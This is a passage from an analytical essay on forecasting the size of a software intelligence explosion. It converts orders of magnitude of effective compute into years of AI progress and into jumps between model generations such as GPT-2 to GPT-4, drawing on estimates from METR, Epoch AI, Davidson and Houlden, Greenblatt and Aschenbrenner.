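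The correction changes the result a lot. The calculation assumes that r falls in equal steps to zero over the roughly ten OOMs between current software and its limits, and that software will cover about three of those OOMs by 2030. With a starting r of 3 instead of 1.7, r would still be 2.1 in 2030, well above the threshold.

The evidence for 9/16 is thin. It comes from two estimates for image recognition made with different methods, and OpenAI's estimate is for an old level of performance rather than a fixed budget. Tillman's doubling times for language models give a similar ratio, 7/13, but that ratio depends on one invention and on the choice of 10^18 FLOP. A cut of about a half is a reasonable guess, but it could easily be a third or three quarters.

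Davidson and Houlden also applied the cut to r but not to the recent pace of software progress. Their simulation starts from that pace, a doubling every three months in their units, which comes partly from language-model data gathered while hardware was growing quickly. If the argument for the cut is right, the starting pace is also too high, and halving it would make everything in the simulation take twice as long.

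### Gains that old methods could never match

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland think the usual estimates err in the other direction. In the takeoff forecast for AI 2027, they point out that Davidson mainly estimates r from gains measured down, such as how much less compute 2025 algorithms need to match 2015 AI systems. They would rather know how much more compute 2015 algorithms would need to match 2025 systems, and they suspect that sometimes no amount would be enough. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would never play as well as the best chess programs even after billions of years of study.

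Davidson doubles r to allow for better capabilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that doubling isn't enough. This adjustment converts better models into an equivalent number of extra copies, assuming that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving capability as much as it has in recent years. It therefore leaves out any method that makes compute itself more productive, as the Transformer did.

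That doesn't make their own higher figure reliable. They get an r of about 4 by assuming that researchers need ten years to automate a median AI researcher and another five to reach the level of the best. Going from 10 to 15 years is about 0.6 doublings of effort. They take the improvement from a survey as about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and 2.3 divided by 0.6 is roughly 4. If the second stage takes ten years instead of five, r falls to 2.3. The calculation also doesn't measure how older algorithms would perform with more compute.

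Davidson and Houlden also mix the two directions. They put the limits of software 6 to 16 OOMs above the first fully automated research system, by which they mean increases in capability at fixed compute. But their evidence on the speed of progress comes largely from the decline in compute needed to reach old capabilities. If new methods have steeper slopes, software could reach those limits faster than the historical rates suggest.

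Their paper describes another way that progress could be faster than the numbers suggest. They write that thirty years of AI progress in one year would require either about 30 OOMs of efficiency gains or a paradigm shift that brings massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute". A reader found this contradictory because any rise in capability at fixed compute raises effective compute by definition, to infinity if necessary.

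The reply was that it depends on which paradigm is used to measure the gain. Suppose that under a new paradigm, doubling compute improves capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A doubling is 0.3 OOMs and a thousandfold increase is 3, so k is ten times larger. If researchers then find efficiency gains of two OOMs within the new paradigm, the old methods would need 20 OOMs more compute to keep up. The progress is the same whether it is counted as two OOMs in the new units or 20 in the old ones. The reader was right about the definition, but a forecaster who kept counting in the new units would make a huge advance look modest.

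Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the training behind reasoning models, is a useful test of the idea. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steve Byrnes, lists it among the changes that don't translate neatly into efficiency. One reader disagreed because a much smaller model with this training can match a larger one without it, so the gain is finite when measured by how much less compute is needed to match the older model. The same reader said the training had also made advanced mathematics and complex programming possible, which were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. On those tasks, the gain might be infinite when measured by how much more compute the older training would need to match the new model.

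On some tasks the gain is clearly finite. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was worth about ten times more pre-training compute, and it could calculate this because ordinary models were still improving on those benchmarks. If ordinary models almost never solve a problem, there is no curve to extrapolate, and researchers cannot tell a very large gain from an infinite one.

This kind of training probably depends on scale too. It rewards successes, so a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn anything, and Tillman reports that small models level off at much lower performance than large ones. Tillman considers strong scale dependence likely but knows of no conclusive experiment. Such an experiment is difficult partly because the main benefit may be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which has no agreed measure.

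### How to adjust a forecast

A forecaster should first find out whether the growth rate behind the forecast comes from years in which hardware was also growing. If it does, and the forecast holds hardware fixed, cutting the number of OOMs gained per year by about half is sensible, unless the source has already done so. A larger cut makes sense if most of the measured progress came from scaling up one or two old inventions, and a smaller one if it came from better data or from methods that worked equally well at several scales. The cut delays when software gains six OOMs without changing what six OOMs would do.

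Whether the gain needs correcting depends on the direction in which it was measured. Greenblatt's effective compute is measured up, so a million-fold gain by his definition needs no correction. If the forecaster got the figure by extending a catch-up trend, they should multiply the number of OOMs by the ratio of the new slope to the old. That ratio was 0.093 to 0.089 for the improvements to the Transformer after 2017, which would turn six OOMs into 6.3, and 0.093 to 0.067 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which would turn six into 8.3. The smaller correction is the better default, because only one architectural change in the MIT study had a large effect on the slope. To justify the larger one, a forecaster would want scaling curves for the new method over several OOMs, close to the budget in question and on tasks that matter.

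The range should be wide in either case. Changing the exponent gap by a quarter moved the MIT total from 3.5 OOMs to between 2.7 and 4.6. The same proportional error on a six-OOM forecast gives a range of about 4.6 to 7.7, which doesn't include any doubt about whether six was right. Larger experiments could narrow the range. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes scaling studies, tests that isolate the effect of data, and trials that give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets.

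Even a wider range doesn't cover the case in which old methods could never reach the new level. It is better to give that case its own probability and to describe directly what the new systems could do, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do with their milestones. Averaging it in as a very large number of OOMs would let that one guess dominate the forecast.

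## Convert the size into years of progress

A million-fold gain is easier to picture as a number of recent years. A year of progress is the improvement AI made in one recent calendar year, from more compute and better software together. To convert a forecast into this unit, divide its size in OOMs by the number of OOMs that effective compute has recently gained each year:

years of progress = OOMs in the forecast ÷ OOMs gained per recent year

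Davidson and Houlden, in their paper for Forethought, estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, or one OOM, so a six-OOM explosion amounts to six years of progress. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, uses about 15-fold, or 1.2 OOMs, which makes the same explosion equal to about five years. Genewein and colleagues also use tenfold, rounded down from 11.25. The unrounded figure would give 5.7 years.

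These rates are close together because they all fit with software efficiency growing roughly threefold a year. Some estimates are higher, as we saw earlier. This table combines three of them with Epoch AI's figure of fivefold yearly growth in training compute:

| Software gain per year | Effective compute per year | Six OOMs in years | Software's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, rounded) | 15-fold | 5.1 | 41% |
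| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 30-fold | 4.1 | 53% |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's guess, with post-training) | 50-fold | 3.5 | 59% |

The faster software improved in the past, the fewer years a fixed number of OOMs represents. But forecasters often get their OOMs by multiplying past software progress by a speed-up, so a higher estimate of past progress also makes the explosion bigger. Suppose automated researchers improve software ten times faster than humans did. In one year they would gain 4.8 OOMs if the human rate was threefold a year, and ten OOMs if it was tenfold a year. The two cases are much closer in years of progress, at 4.1 and 5.9. This is a good reason to use years of progress when the past rate of software improvement is uncertain.

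### Overall years and software years

If hardware stays fixed, software has to supply all of the progress, including the part that new hardware used to supply. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute each contributed half of recent progress. Three years of overall progress in one year then means six years of software progress in one year. The general rule is:

overall years = software years × software's share of recent progress

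With the 41% share in the table, three overall years would take 7.4 software years. With 59%, they would take 5.1.

Years of total AI progress are easy to confuse with years of software progress. One survey asked five AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be with fully automated research, and the geometric mean of their answers was fivefold. The question was about total progress, so Davidson and Houlden treated the answer as tenfold for software. Using five in a model of software progress would make the explosion half as fast as the researchers expected.

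Davidson and Houlden also use an unusual unit for software progress. In their model, software doubles when it improves by as much as would be gained from running twice as many copies of the AI in parallel. They estimate that training efficiency, which most published estimates measure, doubles about every six months. (They start from Epoch AI's figure of eight or nine months for pre-training and shorten it to account for post-training.) But a developer can use a doubling of training efficiency to train a smarter model, which they think helps AI research more than doubling the number of copies, so by their measure software doubles every three months.

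A million-fold gain is about 20 doublings. If the gain is in training efficiency, which doubles every six months, it equals ten years of software progress, or five years of overall progress. If the gain is in the number of equally useful copies, which doubles every three months, it equals five years of software progress, or 2.5 years of overall progress. A forecaster who measures the gain in one unit but uses the other unit's doubling time will be off by a factor of two.

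Even within one unit, Davidson and Houlden's figures are slightly inconsistent. Training efficiency that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year. If that is half of all progress, effective compute grows 16-fold a year rather than tenfold, and six OOMs take five years rather than six. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it shows that a gap of one year should mean little to a forecaster.

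### Three years of progress in one

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden published the forecast that made this unit familiar. They gave a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. For the same amounts of progress within four months, they gave about 40% and 10%. These amounts of progress are all measured in overall years.

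Davidson and Houlden's model starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster. Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The feedback loop then runs with compute held fixed, while improvements get harder to find and software approaches its limits. They ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs and counted how often it produced a given amount of progress within a year.

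Davidson and Houlden's headline numbers closely follow their guess about the initial speed-up. If the pace stayed constant after the first jump, three years of overall progress in one year would require software to improve six times faster than before, and ten years would require a 20-fold increase. They spread their probability evenly over the logarithm of the speed-up, from 2 to 32, so the chance of a speed-up of at least sixfold is ln(32/6) ÷ ln(32/2), or 60%, and the chance of at least 20-fold is 17%. The full simulation gives similar chances, 57% and 18%, because progress accelerates in some runs and fades in others, and the effects nearly cancel out at these two thresholds.

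The chance of extreme results is less stable. In a variant where AI systems gradually speed up research for five years before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute this to the more aggressive inputs in that variant, where returns to research are better and software starts further from its limits. They describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

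### Which year?

Davidson and Houlden compare their speed-ups with the pace of 2020 to 2024. AI has improved faster since then, at least on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave figures for the time in between:

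| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Pace relative to the long-run trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend to 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold | 1 |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold | 1.1 |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold | 1.6 |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.9 |

By this measure, one year of AI progress now equals nearly two years at the old pace. Over five years, the tasks would become about 400 times longer at the old pace and about 100,000 times longer at the new one.

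The 3.6-month figure can't go directly into the conversion formula, because tenfold growth in time horizons is different from tenfold growth in effective compute. Both figures are ten only by coincidence. The 3.6 months shows that the pace has changed, but not how many OOMs of effective compute are now gained each year.

The doubling time, which is what matters for counting years, is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But METR warned in January 2026 that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks, and that it had measured human times for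 only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long each task takes humans with how hard AI systems found it. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed this easy range by early 2025. This makes the recent speed-up more impressive, because doublings came faster even though they required more improvement.

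Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration and found one on three metrics, mostly concerned with programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models work on without external tools. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration. Still, developers have aimed much of their recent training at programming and mathematics, so 2026 may have brought two years of progress at the old pace in those subjects and closer to one year elsewhere.

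### Taking out the acceleration that AI has already caused

The faster pace is a problem for the conversion if AI systems are partly causing it. METR studied this at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR put the pace at 1.9 times that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. From all its evidence, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

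If AI's share of a doubling is 80%, measured in logarithms, AI has sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

Greenblatt's five years are measured at the pace human researchers would have kept up without AI, with staff and compute still growing as usual. Picturing five more years like 2026 therefore counts AI's contribution twice, in the forecast speed-up and in the year used as the unit. The table shows the size of the error. It starts from Greenblatt's 15-fold rate, applies METR's estimate of a doubling, and assumes that the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as in the AI Futures Project's model.

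| Year used as the unit | OOMs per year | Six OOMs in years |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | 1.18 | 5.1 |
| The year to October 2026, without AI's contribution | 1.38 | 4.3 |
| The year to October 2026, as it happened | 2.35 | 2.6 |

All three answers describe the same six OOMs. Five years at the pace of the year to October 2026 would add up to nearly twelve OOMs, so a reader who assumed that pace would overestimate the gain by a factor of about a million.

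Greenblatt gives an example of the same correction with a different measure. Suppose AI systems go from the level of a company's median employee to fully automating its research during 2027, while overall progress runs three times faster than it would have without AI. That improvement would take one calendar year but three years of progress at the ordinary rate. If the next year brought five years of progress at the ordinary rate, the systems would improve 5/3, or about 1.7, times as much as they did in 2027. Without the correction, the forecast would be five times as much.

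A forecaster could instead state the speed-up relative to the recent, already accelerated pace and make no correction. But they would then need to know how large the earlier acceleration was, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. For now, I would use the pace before October 2025 as the standard unit, because AI had contributed less to it, and give the dates with every figure.

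The faster pace may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same trend before and after. In that case, 2026 would be a poor guide to other years. But Mowshowitz argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out, since including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post responding to METR's January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's November estimate shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

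### A year assumes that inputs keep growing

Developers hired more researchers and bought more hardware in each of the years over which these rates were measured, so a year of progress is more than a fixed team with a fixed stock of chips would achieve in twelve months. This matters when someone uses the acceleration of 2026 to predict what will happen once hardware stops growing.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if AI doubles overall progress by improving software alone, software must be improving by more than twice its old rate, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic study.) The arithmetic follows from the split between software and compute. Let s be software's share of progress at the old pace and m the factor by which software speeds up. With compute growing as before, the overall pace is:

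s × m + (1 − s)

Setting this equal to 2 gives m = 1 + 1/s, so m is 3 if software's share was a half and 2.5 if it was two thirds.

If the company keeps improving software three times faster than before but stops adding compute, the compute term disappears and the overall pace falls from 2 to 1.5. It would probably fall further, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and some past software gains depended on growing hardware. A doubling of progress in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about a software-only explosion than it first appears. If a company did keep buying hardware at the usual rate during an explosion, the hardware would add another half a year of progress to each calendar year under Davidson and Houlden's half-and-half split.

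Davidson (2026) adds in *Updates from METR report* that some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. A new technique like that can make one year unusually productive without doing the same for the next.

### What years are good for

The main advantage of measuring in years of progress is that a forecaster can state the size of an explosion without predicting what AI systems will be able to do. Most people who follow AI remember roughly how much it improved over the last three years, but hardly anyone has an intuition for three OOMs of effective compute. Using years also makes it harder to be impressed by a number just because it is large. Greenblatt considers years a reasonable aid to intuition, but admits that it isn't obvious what five more years of progress would look like starting from systems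 that can already do all of a company's research.

The conversion is difficult partly because different skills improve at different speeds. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement as well as tasks with checkable answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to measure is a large part of research, so a year of progress in programming could advance an automated lab by much less than a year if the lab is short of good judgement.

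Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar complaint about time horizons, using internal data from OpenAI and Google on their models' work at the companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant ratio would not affect a count of years, because both measures would still double at the same rate. But Naam finds that the ratio at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026. If that continues, a year of progress on benchmarks will bring less than a year of progress on the companies' own work, so a forecaster who converts six OOMs into five years should say which kind of progress those years measure.

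## Compare the size with past model generations

A number of years is easier to picture with a familiar model at each end. A forecaster might say, for example, that an intelligence explosion would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised this comparison in June 2024 with *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of a series called *Situational Awareness*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Aschenbrenner used it to mean AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.)

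### Counting from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Aschenbrenner counted the orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, then estimated how many more would follow. GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times more training compute than GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Aschenbrenner added one to two OOMs for better algorithms. Four years of progress at half an OOM a year would give two, but the gain could be smaller because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 well before its release. The total is 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

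This total leaves out what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling, meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples are training on human ratings, reasoning step by step before answering, and using tools. Such changes raised GPT-4's success rate on one set of METR's tasks from 5% straight after pre-training to 20% in the version OpenAI first released, and to nearly 40% with later post-training and better tools.

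Forecasts of software progress usually include gains from unhobbling, so a fair comparison should too. If unhobbling multiplied effective compute by 5 to 30, the typical range for one post-training method, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was between 5.2 and 7.5 OOMs. A million-fold gain, or 6 OOMs, would then be between 80% and 115% of that jump.

Aschenbrenner expected another three to six OOMs in the four years after GPT-4, up to the end of 2027, with a best guess of five. About two or three would come from hardware and one to three from algorithms. With five more OOMs, a company could repeat a three-month training run in about a minute. Further unhobbling would turn chatbots into agents that could work on a project for weeks. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of AI researchers by 2027.

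### What the models could do

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. The magazine Lawfare called the GPT-4 comparison a leap of faith, and Aschenbrenner admitted that all such comparisons are flawed. Specific tasks and scores show the differences better. The examples below come from Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and, for the later model o3, the technology site Beebom.

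| Model | What it could do | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Write a few plausible sentences and answer some simple factual questions | Struggled to count to five. Its summaries were barely better than three random sentences from the article |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Write several coherent paragraphs, correct grammar and do basic arithmetic | A year later, the best models still solved only about 5% of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems |
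| GPT-3.5 (2022) | Hold a useful conversation, as the model behind ChatGPT | Scored 213 out of 400 on the US bar exam, around the 10th percentile |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Scored 298 on the bar exam and solved 43% of MATH | Scored about 40% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, and fixed about 2% of the real software problems in SWE-bench |
| o3 (2025) | Scored 83% on GPQA Diamond and fixed 69% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified | Scored 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions |

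On MATH, a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, a level GPT-4 had already reached. On GPQA, people with PhDs in the relevant subject score about 80%, and o3 scored slightly higher. The two SWE-bench figures are less comparable, because o3 was tested on a version whose problems had been checked. By mid-2024, additional software for planning and using tools had also raised scores on the original benchmark from 2% to between 14% and 23%.

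Exam results can exaggerate a jump in capability. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Martinez reanalyzed the result and put GPT-4 at only the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified lawyers, according to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025). On the written parts, it was at the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers.

Davidson and Houlden use a longer period of the same history, counting three years of progress from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and another three from ChatGPT to o3. At their rate of tenfold growth a year, each three-year period adds three OOMs, so a million-fold gain would match all the progress from GPT-2 to o3. By Aschenbrenner's count, six OOMs without unhobbling would take GPT-2 only about as far as GPT-4. Two more years at one OOM a year would put o3 6.5 to 8 OOMs above GPT-2.

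The difference arises mainly because OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, in little more than a year, which an average rate of tenfold a year doesn't account for. A million-fold gain is therefore probably a bit smaller than the jump from GPT-2 to o3.

### Putting the generations on one scale

No single benchmark covers all these models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score close to zero on problems that o3 can solve, and o3 would get nearly full marks on tests easy enough to tell GPT-2 and GPT-3 apart. The ECI therefore links benchmarks through the models they share. If some models took tests A and B, and others took B and C, both groups' results on B help show how much harder C is than A. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

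The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* predicts the score of any model on any benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α from the known scores, without using release dates or training compute.

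WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a set of abstract visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of about 145, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. If a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

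The AI Futures Project assumes that each OOM of effective compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 it used its model to estimate that the best current score was 161 and rising by 15 points a year. Each OOM therefore adds 15 points if effective compute grows by one OOM a year, or 12.7 points if it grows 15-fold (1.18 OOMs) a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies a lower value, based on Llama models that differed in size but used the same methods within each family. Each OOM of training compute added 0.39 units on the paper's scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. That converts to roughly 9 to 11 ECI points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130.

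| Basis of the estimate | Points per OOM | Three OOMs add | Six OOMs add | Six OOMs in GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year, at one OOM a year | 15 | 45 | 90 | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| 15 points a year, at 1.18 OOMs a year | 12.7 | 38 | 76 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| Llama models of different sizes | 9 to 11 | 28 to 34 | 55 to 68 | 2.2 |

The estimates in the first two rows are probably too high for a gain measured in pre-training compute, because recent ECI growth reflects post-training gains that the rates of 1 and 1.18 OOMs may not fully include. But even by the lowest estimate, a million-fold gain is more than twice the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

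Six OOMs would raise the ECI from 161 to between 216 and 251. Nobody can say what a model with either score could do. The formula predicts 99.65% on WeirdML for a model at 216 and 99.98% for one at 251, a difference smaller than the error rate of many benchmarks. Epoch AI would need much harder tests to tell the two models apart, and it can't accurately measure a test's difficulty until some models do well on it.

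Converting the points into another unit doesn't help much. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ninety points would be 18 doublings, which would lengthen a time horizon of ten hours to over a thousand working years.

### How the 2024 forecast has held up

The ECI also provides a rough check on Aschenbrenner's forecast. Using the table's conversion, GPT-4 would score about 119 to 125. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. At the slope from the Llama models, that gain of 41 to 47 points corresponds to a little over four OOMs in three and a half years. Aschenbrenner's best guess of five OOMs by the end of 2027 implies about 3.7 by September 2026. Progress has therefore matched or slightly exceeded his forecast, although the ECI includes gains from unhobbling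 and his count did not.

Larger training runs contributed less of the gain than Aschenbrenner expected. The largest run Epoch AI had recorded by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only 1.1 to 1.8 OOMs more than GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

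Aschenbrenner was right that models would learn to think for longer and work as agents. We still don't know whether they will do the full work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027. In METR's November tests, they could not yet design useful evaluations.

### GPT-4.5 as a test

If each OOM brings a predictable improvement, a model trained with ten times more effective compute should be noticeably better. OpenAI tried such an increase with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), called it perhaps the only model at that time with a solid tenfold increase, but thought it didn't seem much better than models trained with far less compute. Many users agreed.

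On benchmarks, however, the gain was close to what the method predicts. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before the reasoning models, scores 1.77. The gain of 0.32 is a little below the 0.39 expected for one OOM, but within the 0.28 to 0.46 range from the individual Llama families. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend.

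That second result is weaker than it looks because GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4, so some of the gain should have come from better methods. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, ten times more compute plus two years of software progress at the average rate should have added about 1.0 units to GPT-4's score, but GPT-4.5 scored only 0.49 units higher. However, that average rate includes reasoning models, and OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-4.5 to reason in the same way, so a shortfall was likely even if pre-training still worked as well as before.

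Part of the disappointment came from expecting too much of one OOM. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, so GPT-4.5 was only half a generation, as its name suggests. By then users could also compare it with o1, a reasoning model that scored 2.28. GPT-4.5 was also expensive. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input as it did with GPT-4o, and ten times as much for output.

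GPT-4.5 also improved in ways that are hard to notice in a short conversation. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports a huge gain in factual knowledge on the SimpleQA benchmark. OpenAI emphasised fewer made-up answers and better emotional intelligence.

Greenblatt suspects that OpenAI did too little reinforcement learning on GPT-4.5, because it is awkward to do on such a large model. Epoch AI's explanation of why OpenAI then built GPT-5 on a smaller model supports this. In Epoch's rough example, a company spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, it would get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could therefore get a better model sooner by improving post-training than by scaling up pre-training another tenfold.

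A less encouraging explanation is that good training text was running out. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports that members of the GPT-4.5 team no longer saw compute as the main limit on their best models and wanted algorithms that could learn more from the same data. If that is right, more pre-training compute will keep bringing smaller gains until someone finds such algorithms.

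The benchmark scores favour the milder explanations, but results from one model can't rule out a shortage of data. GPT-4.5 used one more OOM of pre-training, without matching progress in post-training, and achieved about 30% of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At that rate, six OOMs would produce about 1.8 such jumps, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 in the earlier table.

### Using these jumps above expert level

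The biggest problem with this method is that most of the jumps used to calibrate it were below the level of human experts. GPT-2 wrote like a small child, so its successors could learn from billions of pages by people who wrote better. An AI that already matches the best researchers has no such text to learn from. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this in discussing AlphaGo, which first imitated human Go players and then surpassed them by playing against itself. He wrote that finding an equivalent of self-play for language models would be the key to surpassing human intelligence.

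The schoolchild comparison also doesn't help us estimate capability beyond the best adults. Aschenbrenner estimated that AI was developing about three times as fast as a child. At that speed, another four years would take it from the level of an 18-year-old to that of a 30-year-old.

The past jumps are also hard to use as a comparison because they mixed several kinds of improvement. Hardware supplied between 64% and 80% of Aschenbrenner's OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in a total that excludes unhobbling. A software explosion would have to produce a jump of the same size with no new hardware. If software gains work differently at the frontier, as they might for the reasons discussed earlier, two jumps with the same number of OOMs could have quite different results.

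Defenders of the method reply that progress has stayed smooth through several changes in how developers achieve it. Aschenbrenner points to consistent scaling trends over more than 15 OOMs of effective compute. OpenAI found the familiar pattern of more compute giving better performance in o3's reinforcement learning. Greenblatt observes that METR's time horizons grew surprisingly smoothly during the switch to reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, even though the second jump relied much more on post-training.

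This is good evidence that progress can continue when methods change, but weaker evidence that each OOM always adds the same amount of capability. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Aschenbrenner also concedes that finding a consistent trend usually depends on choosing the right graph. People who choose the graph after seeing the data can make progress look smoother than it was.

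Progress showed no obvious break when o3 passed the PhD-level score on GPQA. But experts wrote those questions and knew the answers, whereas AIs that surpass the best human researchers would face problems that nobody has solved.

The jump from GPT-4 to o3 or GPT-5 is therefore a better guide than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It relied more on reinforcement learning and less on imitating human text, and it brought models to expert level in some subjects. But the gains were largest in mathematics and programming, so they probably overstate how much the same number of OOMs would improve an AI's judgement about which research to do.

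## Divide the gain among copies, speed and quality

A company whose software becomes a million times more efficient could divide the gain among building a smarter model, running more copies of the model it already has, and running those copies faster. Depending on the split, it might have a huge workforce of very good researchers or a smaller one of researchers better than any human, so a forecaster has to decide how the company would divide the gain.

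### What a fourfold gain buys

Suppose researchers find methods that need only a quarter of the training compute for any given level of performance. An equally good model is then cheaper both to train and to run. In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden put the reduction in running costs at a factor of two to four.

The lower figure follows from the Chinchilla rule that model size and training text grow in proportion, so a run with a quarter of the compute has half the parameters and half the text. Producing each token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, so the smaller model needs half as much compute per token. The higher figure applies when the new methods reduce the compute needed to run a model by the same factor as the compute needed to train it.

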